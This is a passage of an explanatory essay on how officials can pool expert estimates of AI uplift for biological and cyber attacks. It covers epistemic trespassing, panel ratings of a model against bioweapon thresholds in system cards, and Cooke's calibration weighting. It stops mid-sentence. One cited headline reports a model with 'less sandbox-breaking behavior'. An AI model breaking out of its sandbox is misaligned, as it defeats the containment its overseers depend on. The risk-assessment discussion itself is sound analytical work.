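A plain average gives the virologist's guess about how many people attempt attacks the same weight as the threat analyst's estimate. An official who finds that absurd may prefer to work out which specialty the question belongs to and adopt that specialty's view. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. The question belongs to one specialty.
2. Members of that specialty know more about it than other people do.
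3. People who know less about a question should adopt the view of those who know more.

All three are true for many questions. Someone who wants to know how long a virus survives on a steel door handle should ask a virologist, and averaging the answer with a terrorism researcher's would not improve it. None of the three is as simply true for AI uplift.

### Whether the question has an owner

The usual term for experts who stray outside their field comes from the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne. *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2018) defines a trespasser as someone who is competent to judge in one field but passes judgment in another where they are not. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for his campaign against nuclear weapons, and then announced that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Researchers tested the treatment and found that it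 didn't have the effects he claimed.

Ballantyne's definitions count against deference, though stories like this seem to favour it. He treats a field as a set of questions, and an expert as someone with enough evidence to answer them and enough skill to interpret that evidence. Many questions need evidence or skills from several fields, and he calls these "hybridized". For instance, palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all work on what caused the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous, and none of those fields can settle it alone.

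No single specialty can answer how many AI-assisted attacks will succeed each year, because the answer takes knowledge of motives, laboratory work and AI models. A virologist or threat analyst who gives a figure for the total risk is therefore making judgments outside their own field.

Ballantyne thinks trespassers usually have two good options. They can learn the other field, as the philosopher Al Mele did when neuroscientists claimed to have shown that free will is an illusion, or they can give confident answers only to narrower questions that their own field can handle. If they do neither, they should become less confident. This advice is weaker than the third premise, because an outsider can lose confidence in their own view without adopting anybody else's.

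Ballantyne also considers the excuses trespassers might offer. One is that their skills carry over to the new field, and superforecasters rely on a similar claim when they estimate biological risks. He is doubtful because skills often fail to transfer even between similar tasks. In one study he cites, Brazilian children who did sums correctly while selling food in the street couldn't solve similar problems on paper at school. He thinks people who claim that their skills carry over should demonstrate it, just as a classical pianist who claims he can play jazz without having studied it should sit down and play. Superforecasters have demonstrated such skill reasonably well once, when their median forecast for unaided beginners in the Active Site trial came close to the result. They forecast AI progress less accurately than the experts did.

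People who don't know enough to answer a question well often don't know enough to notice that they answered it badly. Ballantyne expects this Dunning-Kruger effect to keep many trespassers confident. So a minister can't rely on experts to speak up when a question is outside their field. She could ask each expert which of the three components they would rather not estimate, and be wary of anyone equally willing to estimate all three.

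### Knowing a practice without performing it

It isn't obvious who counts as a member of a specialty either. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish people who can do a kind of work from those who only understand it well enough to discuss it properly with the people who do. A 2008 review in American Scientist describes the first ability, contributory expertise, as having enough skill and tacit knowledge to take part fully in an activity, such as running experiments in a specialised science. The second, interactional expertise, comes from spending a long time among practitioners. A sociologist who has studied a group of physicists for years may have it without being able to run their experiments.

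Many people who advise governments on AI uplift understand a field they have never worked in. A biosecurity analyst may have talked to virologists for a decade without growing a cell culture, and an AI evaluator may have learned a good deal of virology while helping to write a test. Deferring only to practitioners would exclude these advisers, yet they may be the only panel members who can follow both the virologist and the threat analyst.

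The Imitation Game, a test from Collins and Evans's research programme, checks for interactional expertise. A judge from the field sends the same questions to a practitioner and to the person under test, then tries to tell from the answers which is which. A minister's staff could arrange a version of this for a panel. It would expose an adviser who had only picked up the vocabulary, but it wouldn't show whether an adviser could make accurate predictions. Most virologists would pass, yet as a group they expected more than four times as many beginners to succeed without AI as actually did.

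Specialist knowledge doesn't always follow qualifications. Collins and Evans re-examined a case from Cumbria, in north-west England, where radioactive fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl accident reached hill farms. The sociologist Brian Wynne had found that the scientists advising the farmers neglected what the farmers knew about their own sheep and land. For AI uplift, the nearest equivalent to the farmers may be the laboratory staff who watched the beginners in the Active Site trial. They probably know more about how often untrained people fail than a professor who teaches only virology students.

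*On interactional expertise*, a philosophical critique of Collins's account, objects that the category is too broad because it puts activists, sociologists, critics, journalists and some science administrators on the same footing. Many commentators in the uplift debate have read the same few studies and can discuss them fluently. Their fluency is a reason to let them explain the debate to a minister, but not to rely on their numerical estimates.

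### Whether the best-qualified specialists predict best

If members of a specialty know more, its most distinguished members should presumably know most. The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope tested this on research into what motivates people. In *Devin G. Pope Says Expert Advice Isn't Always Better*, Pope describes their large online experiment, in which people pressed the A and B keys as quickly as they could. The task had 15 versions with different monetary or psychological incentives. The researchers asked 208 academics who study decision-making, mostly economists and psychologists, to forecast how well each version would work, and asked the same of doctoral students, undergraduates, business students and an online sample.

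*Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2018) found that academics' citations, rank, field and experience of the setting did not correlate with the accuracy of their forecasts. The average of the academics' forecasts came close to the actual results and was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. A decision-maker who relied on the most senior professor in the most relevant field would therefore almost certainly have done worse than one who took the average.

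The academics as a group made more accurate forecasts than the non-experts, but they were no better at ranking the 15 versions by effectiveness. If a minister has money for one safeguard and needs to know which of two threats is worse, she needs only the ranking, and on this evidence specialists might not have much advantage there. If she wants to know whether a threat justifies any safeguard, she needs an accurate estimate of its size.

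DellaVigna and Pope also picked out the most promising non-experts using their effort, confidence and accuracy on some of the questions. This group outperformed the academics on the remaining questions. The forecasters had not expected these results, so people's ordinary sense of whose forecast to trust seems to have been wrong.

This is good evidence against choosing among specialists by seniority, but much weaker evidence against choosing them by specialty. Anyone can imagine how hard they would press a button for a few extra cents, but few people can imagine what goes wrong in a cell culture. All 208 academics studied decision-making, so the study compared neighbouring fields such as economics and psychology. Comparing virologists with terrorism researchers on a laboratory question might give a very different result.

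### Taking each component from its own specialty

Deference has a more careful form, which accepts that the whole question has no owner but assigns an owner to each component. It resembles Ballantyne's advice to retreat to narrower questions, except that an organiser puts the narrow answers back together. In the example panel, the threat analyst supplies the number of attempts, the virologist the chance of success without AI, and the AI evaluator the uplift ratio:

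0.1 × 1% × 5 = 0.5% a year

Without AI the figure would be 0.1%. The result with AI is about a third of the panel's geometric mean and an eleventh of its arithmetic mean. Much of the gap arises because this approach leaves out the evaluator's estimate of one attempt a year. It also uses none of the superforecaster's estimates.

Under this method, each component depends on one person's judgment. If the analyst's figure is twice too high, so is the total, and nobody else's error can cancel it. An organiser can reduce this risk by averaging several analysts' answers, which combines deference between specialties with equal weights inside each one. Even then, a specialty may have no single view to adopt. The people at SaferAI's March workshop knew both security and AI, but they still split into two camps over the same component.

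Taking components from different people has the same problem as pooling each component separately, since two experts may mean different things by an attempt. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that five people attempt an attack in a typical decade. One is trained and determined, with a 5% chance of success, and the other four are amateurs with no chance. A threat analyst who counts only serious plots would estimate 0.1 attempts a year with a 5% chance each. A virologist who counts everyone would estimate 0.5 attempts a year with an average chance of 1%. Both are right, and both estimates give a total risk without AI of 0.5% a year.

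The two experts on the example panel gave exactly these figures. But an organiser who takes the attempts from the analyst and the success rate from the virologist gets 0.1 × 1%, or 0.1%, which is a fifth of the 0.5% that both experts estimated. Taking them the other way round gives 0.5 × 5%, or 2.5%, which is five times their estimate. The organiser doesn't see the mismatch because this method discards the half of each expert's answer that would have revealed it.

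The uplift ratio has the same problem. A ratio of 5 may be reasonable for beginners who start from a 1% chance, but it can't apply to people who already succeed more than 20% of the time. If the analyst's 0.1 describes a world without AI, and AI would double the number of attempts, the method should give 1% instead of 0.5%.

Ballantyne notes that experts can stay within their field by making conditional claims, of the form "if this is true, then that follows", which suggests a partial solution. An organiser could begin by agreeing with everyone on a description of the attacker, including training, money and time, so that every estimate is about the same people. The evaluator would say what a current model can do for such a person. The analyst would estimate how many such people would try with that help, and the virologist would estimate how often they would succeed without it. This takes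 longer than collecting three numbers by email, and the experts lose some independence because they have to talk to one another.

### Two claims on the uplift ratio

An organiser could reasonably defer to either the AI evaluator or the bench scientist on the uplift ratio, since the evaluator knows what the model can do and the bench scientist knows what happens when a beginner tries to follow advice. In the example panel, the evaluator estimates 5 and the virologist 1.2, so the choice between them changes the answer more than fourfold. The table shows the yearly chance of a successful attack with AI under four ways of assigning the estimates to experts, all using the virologist's 1% for success without AI.

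| Attempts per year from | Uplift ratio from | Yearly chance with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Threat analyst (0.1) | AI evaluator (5) | 0.5% |
| Threat analyst (0.1) | Virologist (1.2) | 0.12% |
| Superforecaster (0.2) | AI evaluator (5) | 1.0% |
| Superforecaster (0.2) | Virologist (1.2) | 0.24% |

A safeguard that prevents the attack and costs 0.3% of the loss each year is worth buying if we use the evaluator's figure for the ratio, but not if we use the virologist's. The experiments don't settle which expert to defer to, since the written virology test supports the evaluator's figure and the Active Site trial is closer to the virologist's. Each expert may be right about a different stage of the work.

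That suggests dividing the component again, into planning and hands-on laboratory work. Rodriguez and colleagues did something similar for molecular cloning when they used the trial's notebooks to separate wrong choices from failures at the bench. An evaluator could estimate how much a better model would raise the share of people who plan correctly, and a bench scientist could say whether the model would also improve their laboratory technique. But people who plan well are probably better at laboratory work too, so each further division adds another pair of numbers that depend on each other. Ballantyne warns of a similar problem in philosophy, where a question that metaphysicians thought was safely theirs turned out to draw on other fields.

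Deferring to the most relevant specialty requires someone to decide which specialty that is. In Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, the economist Noah Smith objects that Ballantyne's essay raises the question of who assigns intellectual territory without really answering it. He also thinks Ballantyne neglects the possible benefits of trespassing. Smith's objection is serious for the uplift debate, because the specialty that a government names as most relevant can expect more seats on panels and probably more research money. As the table shows, an official who assigns the uplift ratio to a specialty has also largely chosen the answer, perhaps without realising it.

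Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, take a position between Smith's and Ballantyne's. They think outsiders with relevant skills and evidence can defend their trespassing more often than most philosophers have recognised, but that skills and evidence alone don't justify it. Outsiders also need a well-developed sense of how and to whom to defer, which Levy and Varley take to mean treating other people's opinions and the shape of the debate very seriously. A minister's advisers may have that sense about economics or defence, where they have worked for years, but lack it about virology.

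Ballantyne suggests that perhaps nobody should trespass alone. A colleague from the other field can test the trespasser's answer, and if it holds up, the trespasser has a better reason to believe it. For the uplift ratio, the virologist and the evaluator could each try to find fault with the other's figure and then say what result would change their own mind. Ballantyne admits that a trespasser can't easily tell whether the colleague represents the other field fairly. An official could reduce that risk by choosing two colleagues who don't work together.

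### How AI companies use specialists' ratings

AI companies have to combine specialists' judgments every time they release a powerful model, and they usually report how they did so in a system card, a document that describes a model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic (2026) gives a detailed account in its June card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards. The card uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use known weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons.

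Panels of specialists tried to get dangerous help from the model and scored its uplift and the feasibility of the resulting plans on standard scales. Other people took part in trials. In one, seven chemists with doctorates used the model and three had only the internet. In another, five teams each combined a biologist, an operational expert and a skilled user of AI. Anthropic's specialists wrote up the findings and colleagues commented. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer then decided what the findings meant for its risk assessment, including how much the specialists' ratings counted. The card gives no formula for combining those ratings.

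The ratings were mixed. Experts described Mythos 5 as the strongest model they had evaluated, and several said it had done work they would otherwise have taken to a consultant. The specialists who wrote plans with the model's help rated most of those plans feasible, but they were judging their own work. In the trial with five teams, examiners found at least one critical gap in every plan. Anthropic couldn't test any of the biological designs in a laboratory before release.

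Frontier Design, an outside evaluator, compared specialists with generalists by pairing six biologists with AI experts and giving each pair 16 hours to work out how to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. Independent graders preferred the plans of two generalist pairs to those of all three specialist pairs. Anthropic saw this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage, and called it the strongest single piece of evidence for CB-2. With only six pairs, though, generalists would take the top two places by chance one time in five even if specialty made no difference.

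Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but said the judgment was much less clear than for earlier models. It cited the model's weak original ideas and poor strategic judgment. It also gave less weight to impressive test results because, in its experience, AI does worse in real work than on well-defined tests. Anthropic said it knew this effect best from software engineering and believed it held in biology too. Ballantyne wants people to back up this kind of claim, that knowledge from one field carries over to another. The gap between results on the written tests and in the Active Site trial gives Anthropic's claim some support.

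The company couldn't say with full confidence whether the model had crossed the CB-1 threshold, and treated it as having done so because it had no compelling evidence to the contrary. It also gave Fable 5, the version for general use, new safeguards that block advanced biology requests, even though it had concluded that the model was below CB-2. Both decisions made it less important to know which specialists were right. If a safeguard is already in place and the more worried rater is wrong, the main harm is to legitimate users.

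By September, raters disagreed about the level of a successor, Mythos 5.1. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the system card, reports that most of them thought the model could do most steps but left narrow gaps. Some rated it as a knowledgeable specialist, and nobody rated it as a world-leading expert. Because the CB-2 threshold concerns world-leading expertise, the disagreement between the lower two grades didn't affect the decision.

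That agreement is less reassuring if there were few raters. *Review of the CB Risk Determination* (2026), an outside assessment of the same card, agreed that the model was probably below CB-2 but warned that the ratings may have come from fewer than ten experts, only three of them on chemical weapons. If a quarter of all chemists would have given the top grade, a panel of three would have a 42% chance of including none of them, compared with 6% for a panel of ten. The reviewers also objected that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of the chemical and biological risks, although it had given outsiders a near-final version of the model to examine for other risks.

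Three outside bodies, the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design, examined the model behind the next version, Mythos 5.2, before its release in November, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says outside evaluators' findings contribute to its decisions, but it still makes those decisions itself.

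Raters have less to disagree about in computer security, because they don't need a panel to decide whether a model found a known flaw. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 on 1,829 software flaws that were already public, and the model found 89.6% of them. Experts would still have to judge how much that ability helps a criminal gang, and SaferAI's participants disagreed about that.

OpenAI has experts try to get dangerous help from its models, as it did for biology and cybersecurity in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), and it has also been developing biology tests with known answers. One of the tests for GPT-6.2, described by Turner (2026) in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, uses 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. The model reads about each experiment and estimates the probability that it will support a given hypothesis. The academics contribute results instead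 of opinions, so there are no ratings to reconcile. OpenAI calls the test exploratory, and 21 results are too few to show which of two good forecasters is better. Putting the same questions to the specialists on a panel would be an inexpensive way to find out whether they can predict experiments in their own subject.

The people who used Mythos 5.2 and the people who graded the results gave very different impressions of it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's report that 13 of 16 participants in one exercise, and 14 of 16 in another, thought they couldn't have finished in 16 hours without the model. But graders had never given any report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Both groups may be right, since a model can help people finish a poor plan quickly. Participants' impressions may also be unreliable, since the software developers METR studied thought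 AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. In this exercise the best report came from a team of specialists, the opposite of the June result.

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2, but complains that Anthropic hasn't made clear what score would have put it above. To answer him, a company would have to decide in advance how many raters must give the top grade for a model to cross the threshold. If one of ten specialists were enough, and each had an independent 5% chance of giving the top grade wrongly, a model safely below the threshold would be judged to have crossed it about 40% of the time. Requiring a majority would almost eliminate false alarms, but if only two people on the panel knew enough to see a danger, the others could outvote them.

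## Weighting experts by past calibration

An organiser who doesn't want to choose experts' weights personally can base them on how well each expert answers seed questions, which have checkable answers. The best-known method of this kind is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke and colleagues proposed in the 1980s. According to Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, European and American nuclear regulators used it in the 1990s. The World Health Organization later used it for food-borne disease, and it guided decisions during the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat.

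### From ten answers to a weight

A seed question should come from the expert's own field and have an answer the expert can't already know. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis*, weighted eight experts on the American steel industry. Their example of a seed question is what share of the country's pig iron Indiana used in a given period.

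For each seed, the expert gives a median and the 5th and 95th percentiles. If the expert is well calibrated, then over many seeds about 5% of the true answers will fall below the 5th percentile, 45% between the 5th percentile and the median, 45% between the median and the 95th percentile, and 5% above the 95th.

The calibration score measures how far the actual hit rates are from those figures. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the formulas:

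relative information = sum over the four ranges of observed share × ln(observed share ÷ expected share)

calibration score = chance that a chi-square variable with 3 degrees of freedom is larger than 2 × N × relative information

Here N is the number of seeds and ln is the natural logarithm. The relative information is zero when the hit rates are exactly as expected and grows as they move away from the expected rates. The chi-square distribution describes how large the result would get by luck alone. It has three degrees of freedom because the four shares add up to 100%, so any three determine the fourth. The score is therefore roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly.

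Suppose two experts each answer ten seeds:

| | Below 5th percentile | 5th percentile to median | Median to 95th percentile | Above 95th percentile | 2 × N × relative information | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected hits | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Careful expert | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Overconfident expert | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 15.0 | 0.002 |

Six of the ten true answers were outside the overconfident expert's 90% ranges, when only about one should have been. This expert's relative information is 2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3 ÷ 0.05) + 2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2 ÷ 0.45), or 0.75, and multiplying by 20 gives 15.0.

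Small differences between good scores mean little. A perfectly calibrated expert is equally likely to get any score between 0 and 1, so an expert who scores 0.83 may be no better than one who scores 0.4. The model still weights experts by these scores.

It also rewards informativeness. For each seed, the organiser finds the smallest interval that contains the true answer and every expert's numbers, and extends it by 10% at each end. Informativeness measures how far the expert's probabilities are from an even spread over that interval:

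informativeness = sum over the four ranges of expected share × ln(expected share ÷ share of the interval that the range covers)

Suppose the interval runs from 0 to 100. The careful expert's percentiles are 20, 50 and 80, which gives an informativeness of 0.23. The overconfident expert's are 40, 50 and 60, which gives 1.15. If every seed looked like this, the product of calibration and informativeness would be 0.19 for the careful expert and 0.002 for the overconfident one. The careful expert would get 99% of the weight, although the overconfident expert was five times as informative. Calibration usually outweighs informativeness like this. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that calibration scores typically vary by a factor of about ten thousand in a panel of five experts with ten seeds.

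In the last step, the organiser sets a cut-off, and experts whose calibration score is below it get no weight, however informative they are. To choose the cut-off, the organiser tries different values, scores each resulting pool on the seed questions as if it were another expert, and keeps the value with the best score. The organiser then scales the remaining weights to add up to 1 and uses them to average the experts' whole probability distributions for the questions that matter.

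Averaging the experts' percentiles would be simpler than averaging their distributions, but it can produce a range that no expert believes. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the ends gives 5 to 6, while averaging the distributions keeps both possibilities. In a study at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of their medians was 533, but the median of their averaged distributions was close to the true number.

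Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether the weights give experts a reason to answer every seed question honestly. With only ten seed questions, they may not. An expert whose ranges contain all ten answers, with five on each side of the medians, gets a calibration score of 0.55, because one answer in ten should fall outside the ranges. The expert could raise the score to 0.83 by making one estimate absurdly high and another absurdly low. Colson and Cooke point out that the model rewards honesty in the long run, but a panel of busy specialists seldom answers enough seed questions for that to help.

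### What the weights do to the example panel

Suppose the four invented experts have earned weights of 0.1 for the virologist, 0.2 for the threat analyst, 0.1 for the AI evaluator and 0.6 for the superforecaster. Applying them to the experts' yearly chances of a successful attack with AI gives

0.1 × 0.6% + 0.2 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% + 0.6 × 0.3% = 2.4%

The result is 2.4%, down from 5.5% with equal weights. The evaluator still contributes 2.0 of those 2.4 percentage points, despite having a sixth of the superforecaster's weight.

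In an arithmetic mean, each expert contributes their weight multiplied by their estimate. The evaluator's estimate is 67 times the superforecaster's, and a weight six times smaller can't offset that. The evaluator's weight would have to fall to about 2.4% before the other three experts together contributed as much. The same property kept both ranges in the example above. As Dong and colleagues put it, an average of distributions includes every value that any expert considers plausible. A geometric mean with the same weights would give 0.6%.

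However, the cut-off can leave the evaluator with no weight at all. The other three experts' weighted mean is 0.5%. A safeguard that costs 1% of the loss each year is worth buying at 2.4% but not at 0.5%, so the decision would depend on whether the evaluator's calibration score fell just above or just below the cut-off. One seed question could move the score across it, since Colson and Cooke say that removing a single seed question can change an expert's calibration score by a factor of three or more.

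### Whether performance weights beat equal weights

Most early comparisons tested the weights on the same seeds that had produced them. Performance weights nearly always win such tests, and they beat equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies from 2006 to 2015 that Colson and Cooke analysed. But these tests favour performance weights over equal weights, because performance weights reward whoever did well on those particular seeds, partly by luck, and the organiser has chosen the cut-off that scores best on them.

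A fairer test is to hide some of the seeds, calculate the weights from the rest, and score both methods on the hidden ones. Clemen did this for 14 studies, hiding one seed at a time. Performance weights won in nine. They would win at least nine about 21% of the time if each method were equally likely to win. In his reply, Cooke (2008) called this the most important issue Clemen had raised. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng then ran similar tests and found that performance weights were significantly better across 28 studies, but not when they extended the analysis to 40. Colson and Cooke note that some of Lin and Cheng's figures differ a lot from the published ones.

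Cooke argues that hiding one seed at a time is biased against performance weights. For example, two experts predict tosses of a coin that has come up heads and tails equally often. One always says 80% heads and the other 20%, so they get equal weight and their pooled forecast is 50% heads. If the tester hides one tail, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one, and the pooled forecast rises to 68% heads, which gives the hidden tail only a 32% chance. The reverse happens when a head is hidden, so the pooled forecast does worse than 50% on every hidden toss. The example uses a simpler weighting rule than the classical model, but it shows why the size of the hidden set matters.

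Justin Eggstaff and colleagues (2014) avoided the problem by testing every possible way of dividing the seeds in 62 studies. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 45 of them. Colson and Cooke report that the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equally weighted median in 74% of 75 million predictions. Those predictions are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they reuse the same seeds in different combinations. Some of the 62 studies were also parts of larger ones with the same experts.

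Colson and Cooke applied the method to their 33 studies, using 80% of the seeds to set the weights because the weights were fairly stable at that size. Performance weighting scored higher than equal weighting in 26 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. When they averaged over all subset sizes, the count fell to 23, which would happen by chance about 2% of the time. The performance-weighted pool typically scored 1.44 times as high as the equally weighted pool on hidden seeds, compared with 3.36 times in the earlier kind of test, which scored both pools on the seeds that set the weights.

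Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi extended the analysis to 49 studies with 530 experts, and performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 42. These studies include the earlier 33, so the two counts aren't separate evidence. The score was again the product of calibration and informativeness, which the classical model is designed to maximise. On calibration alone, equal weights did better, with an average score of 0.54 against 0.43. Performance weights had the higher combined score because their ranges were much narrower.

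The loss looks small because both scores are close to the 0.5 expected from a perfectly calibrated source, but each test used only two of the ten seeds, which is too few to reveal much overconfidence. Narrower ranges help an engineer choose the thickness of a wall, but a minister worried about a rare disaster may care more about whether the top of the range is high enough.

Equal weights may do well on calibration because averaging widens the combined distribution, which offsets experts' overconfidence. McAndrew and colleagues describe a proof that averaging the distributions of calibrated experts produces a distribution that is too wide. Most experts aren't calibrated, though. About three-quarters of the 530 had calibration scores below 0.05, often because their ranges were too narrow.

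Much of the gain from the procedure seems to come from asking experts for ranges, which doesn't require seed questions. In the 49 studies, the plain average of the experts' medians typically missed the truth by 1.65 times as much as the median of the performance-weighted pool, and by 1.46 times as much as the median of the equally weighted pool. Performance weighting therefore reduced the error by only about 12% compared with equal weighting.

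Cooke and colleagues also tested whether experts really differ or some were just lucky. They shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times, so that each imaginary expert had a mixture of real people's answers. If differences between experts were only noise, the real panel's average calibration should be in the top 5% of shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies, but it was in 20 of them. They estimate that the differences might be noise in about a fifth of panels.

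Their conclusion that this rules out equal weights being as good as performance weights goes too far, because experts can differ in skill even if ten questions are too few to show who is better. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, cite an estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibration would take 1,546 judgments.

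Goldman's advice to look for interests applies here too. Cooke invented the method and co-wrote the two most favourable analyses, and Thomas Mazzuchi, a co-author of the second, also worked on Eggstaff's study. Their data are public, which lessens the concern. Williams and colleagues, a different group, compared methods on one elicitation for a clinical trial of a diagnostic test. The classical model, equal weights and a structured discussion all outperformed the individual experts. The best results came from the discussion, in which experts agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing them all.

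### Seeds that share a cause

The chi-square calculation assumes that the seeds are independent, which they often aren't. Suppose the seeds are the numbers of terrorist attacks in eight regions in the same year. If violence surges worldwide, the actual counts may exceed an expert's 95th percentiles in all eight regions. The expert's score would then reflect eight separate mistakes, although they all came from failing to foresee one surge.

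Calleo simulated perfectly calibrated experts to see how much it matters when seed questions are related. About 5% of these experts should get a calibration score below 0.05, but with 100 strongly related seeds, 68% did, because the seeds contained only as much information as about 13 independent ones. He proposes estimating this effective number and using it instead of N in the formula. If all the experts have the same effective number, their calibration scores stay in the same order but move closer together.

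The change can be large. If the ten seeds in the example above counted as only five, the careful expert's score would rise from 0.83 to 0.93 and the overconfident expert's from 0.002 to 0.06. Once the scores are multiplied by informativeness, the overconfident expert's share of the weight would rise from 1% to 24%.

Calleo also recalculated the scores in 45 published studies. Even if ten seed questions counted as eight, more than 5% of the total weight would shift between experts in 29% of the studies. If they counted as five, that would happen in 44%.

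Correcting the scores didn't improve the pooled estimates in his simulations, however. The uncorrected scores were too low for everybody, but they still gave the least weight to the worst experts. The cut-off made more difference. Performance weights without an optimised cut-off had errors 14% to 19% smaller than equal weights on new questions. With an optimised cut-off, their errors ranged from 6% smaller to 1% larger, because nearly all the weight went to one or two experts and little averaging remained. But in the 49 real studies that Cooke and colleagues analysed, the advantage over equal weights was greatest when the method gave all the weight to the best expert. Calleo built some good and some bad experts into his simulated panels, so real panels may behave differently.

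No formula can fully correct for related seed questions. If all the answers are higher than an expert predicted, the expert may be biased or may have missed a single surprise that raised them all, and one set of answers isn't enough to tell which. An organiser can reduce the problem by choosing seed questions whose answers depend on different causes.

### Finding seeds for AI uplift

Williams and colleagues pass on advice to prefer seed questions about the future to ones about the past, and questions from the expert's own field to ones from neighboring fields. They also cite Clemen's view that the method probably needs more than ten seed questions. AI uplift has three obvious sources of seed questions, each relevant to a different component.

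Trial results are the closest to what a minister wants to know. The Forecasting Research Institute used the Active Site trial to score its forecasters on 12 questions. But those results are now public, so they can't be used to test anyone who has read them. An organiser would have to collect answers before the next trial's results come out, or use unpublished results, as OpenAI did in its biology test for GPT-6.2.

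Answers to questions from the same trial are also correlated. If the beginners are clumsier than expected, they will probably do worse at every task. If the correlation between any two of the 12 questions is 0.5, the 12 are worth between three and four independent seeds under Calleo's formula. At two such trials a year, the rate Righetti hopes for, it would take about a year and a half to get ten independent seeds. Even that estimate is optimistic, because a surprise about beginners in one trial may well recur in the next.

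Trial results make better seed questions about success without AI than about the uplift ratio. An organiser can ask experts how many of the 76 people without AI will finish and score their forecasts against the exact answer, which was five. Forecasts of the true uplift ratio can't be scored this way because the trial could measure it only very roughly. The organiser could ask for the observed ratio instead, but much of that result would be due to luck, so an expert with an excellent understanding of AI could miss badly and one with little could be right.

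Benchmark results arrive much faster. An organiser could ask dozens of questions about the scores that new models will reach within six months, and have most of the answers on time. But these scores depend largely on how fast AI improves, so an expert who underestimates the pace will forecast too low on nearly all of them, as most forecasters did in the 2022 tournament.

The wording of benchmark questions also affects calibration scores. Suppose a forecaster gives 90% ranges for the dates when models will pass each of ten tests, and models have passed six so far. If the organiser scores only those six, the sample contains mostly tests that models passed early. Forecasters who expect slow progress will look worse than they are, because their best predictions may be about the four remaining tests. Asking for the best model score on a fixed date avoids this, since every question can then be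 scored on that date.

An expert who predicts benchmarks well would earn weight on questions about how soon AI models will gain a particular ability. The timing affects the uplift ratio for future models, but that skill is little evidence that the expert can judge how much the ability will help a beginner. The machine-learning experts who forecast the result of METR's software trial were wrong even about the direction of the effect.

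Incident counts are the natural seed questions for experts estimating attempts per year. Calleo's case studies include two panels that estimated numbers of terrorist attacks and conflicts in different regions and periods. In the larger panel, 15 experts answered all 21 seeds, and all had calibration scores below 0.001. The classical model still gave one expert 98% of the weight, because it weights experts only relative to one another. The seeds were related, so the 21 were equivalent to about 11 independent ones. Correcting for this raised that expert's score to 0.047 and reduced their weight to 85%.

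The second panel had eight experts and 18 seed questions, equivalent to about 13. The best expert had a calibration score of 0.08 before the correction and got 86% of the weight, while six of the others got none. Incident counts can therefore distinguish between experts, but the results also suggest that specialists in political violence are often bad at saying how uncertain they are. A minister should see the scores as well as the weights, since a weight of 98% might otherwise look like a strong endorsement.

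Counts of ordinary terrorist attacks are only indirectly relevant to the question about biological ones, but biological incidents are too rare to make good yearly seed questions. Public records suggest about 0.3 ricin incidents a year in the United States. At that rate, a perfectly informed expert would give a 5th percentile of 0, a median of 0 and a 95th percentile of 1, and the true answer would be 0 in about three years out of four. The four ranges defined by these percentiles could not be told apart, so the calibration score would not work. Counts over a decade and across many countries would be larger, but the answers would take too long to arrive, so the questions would have to be about the past.

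Computer crime is the more promising field for weighting experts by past calibration because it has plenty of incidents. But the number of reported ransomware victims depends on how many gangs try, how often they succeed and how many victims report the attack. Criminals may already be using AI, so the counts may also include some uplift. An analyst who predicts these counts well deserves weight on forecasts of them, but that record isn't proof of skill at estimating the uplift ratio.

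| Candidate seeds | Component for which they could earn an expert weight | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trial results | Success without AI; the uplift ratio less reliably | Few trials, with related questions |
| Benchmark scores | Uplift ratio, but only for how soon AI gains an ability | One common cause, the speed of AI progress |
| Incident counts | Attempts per year | Too rare in biology; mixed with success and reporting in computer crime |

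Putting all these seed questions into one set would lose most of their value. The classical model gives each expert a single calibration score for the whole set, so a threat analyst who was excellent on incident counts and very poor on laboratory trials would get a middling weight on both. Separate sets would let experts earn different weights for different components, but with three sets of ten, they would have to answer thirty questions before reaching the ones about AI uplift.

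Separate weights could change the example panel's answer again. In the order virologist, threat analyst, AI evaluator and superforecaster, suppose the weights are:

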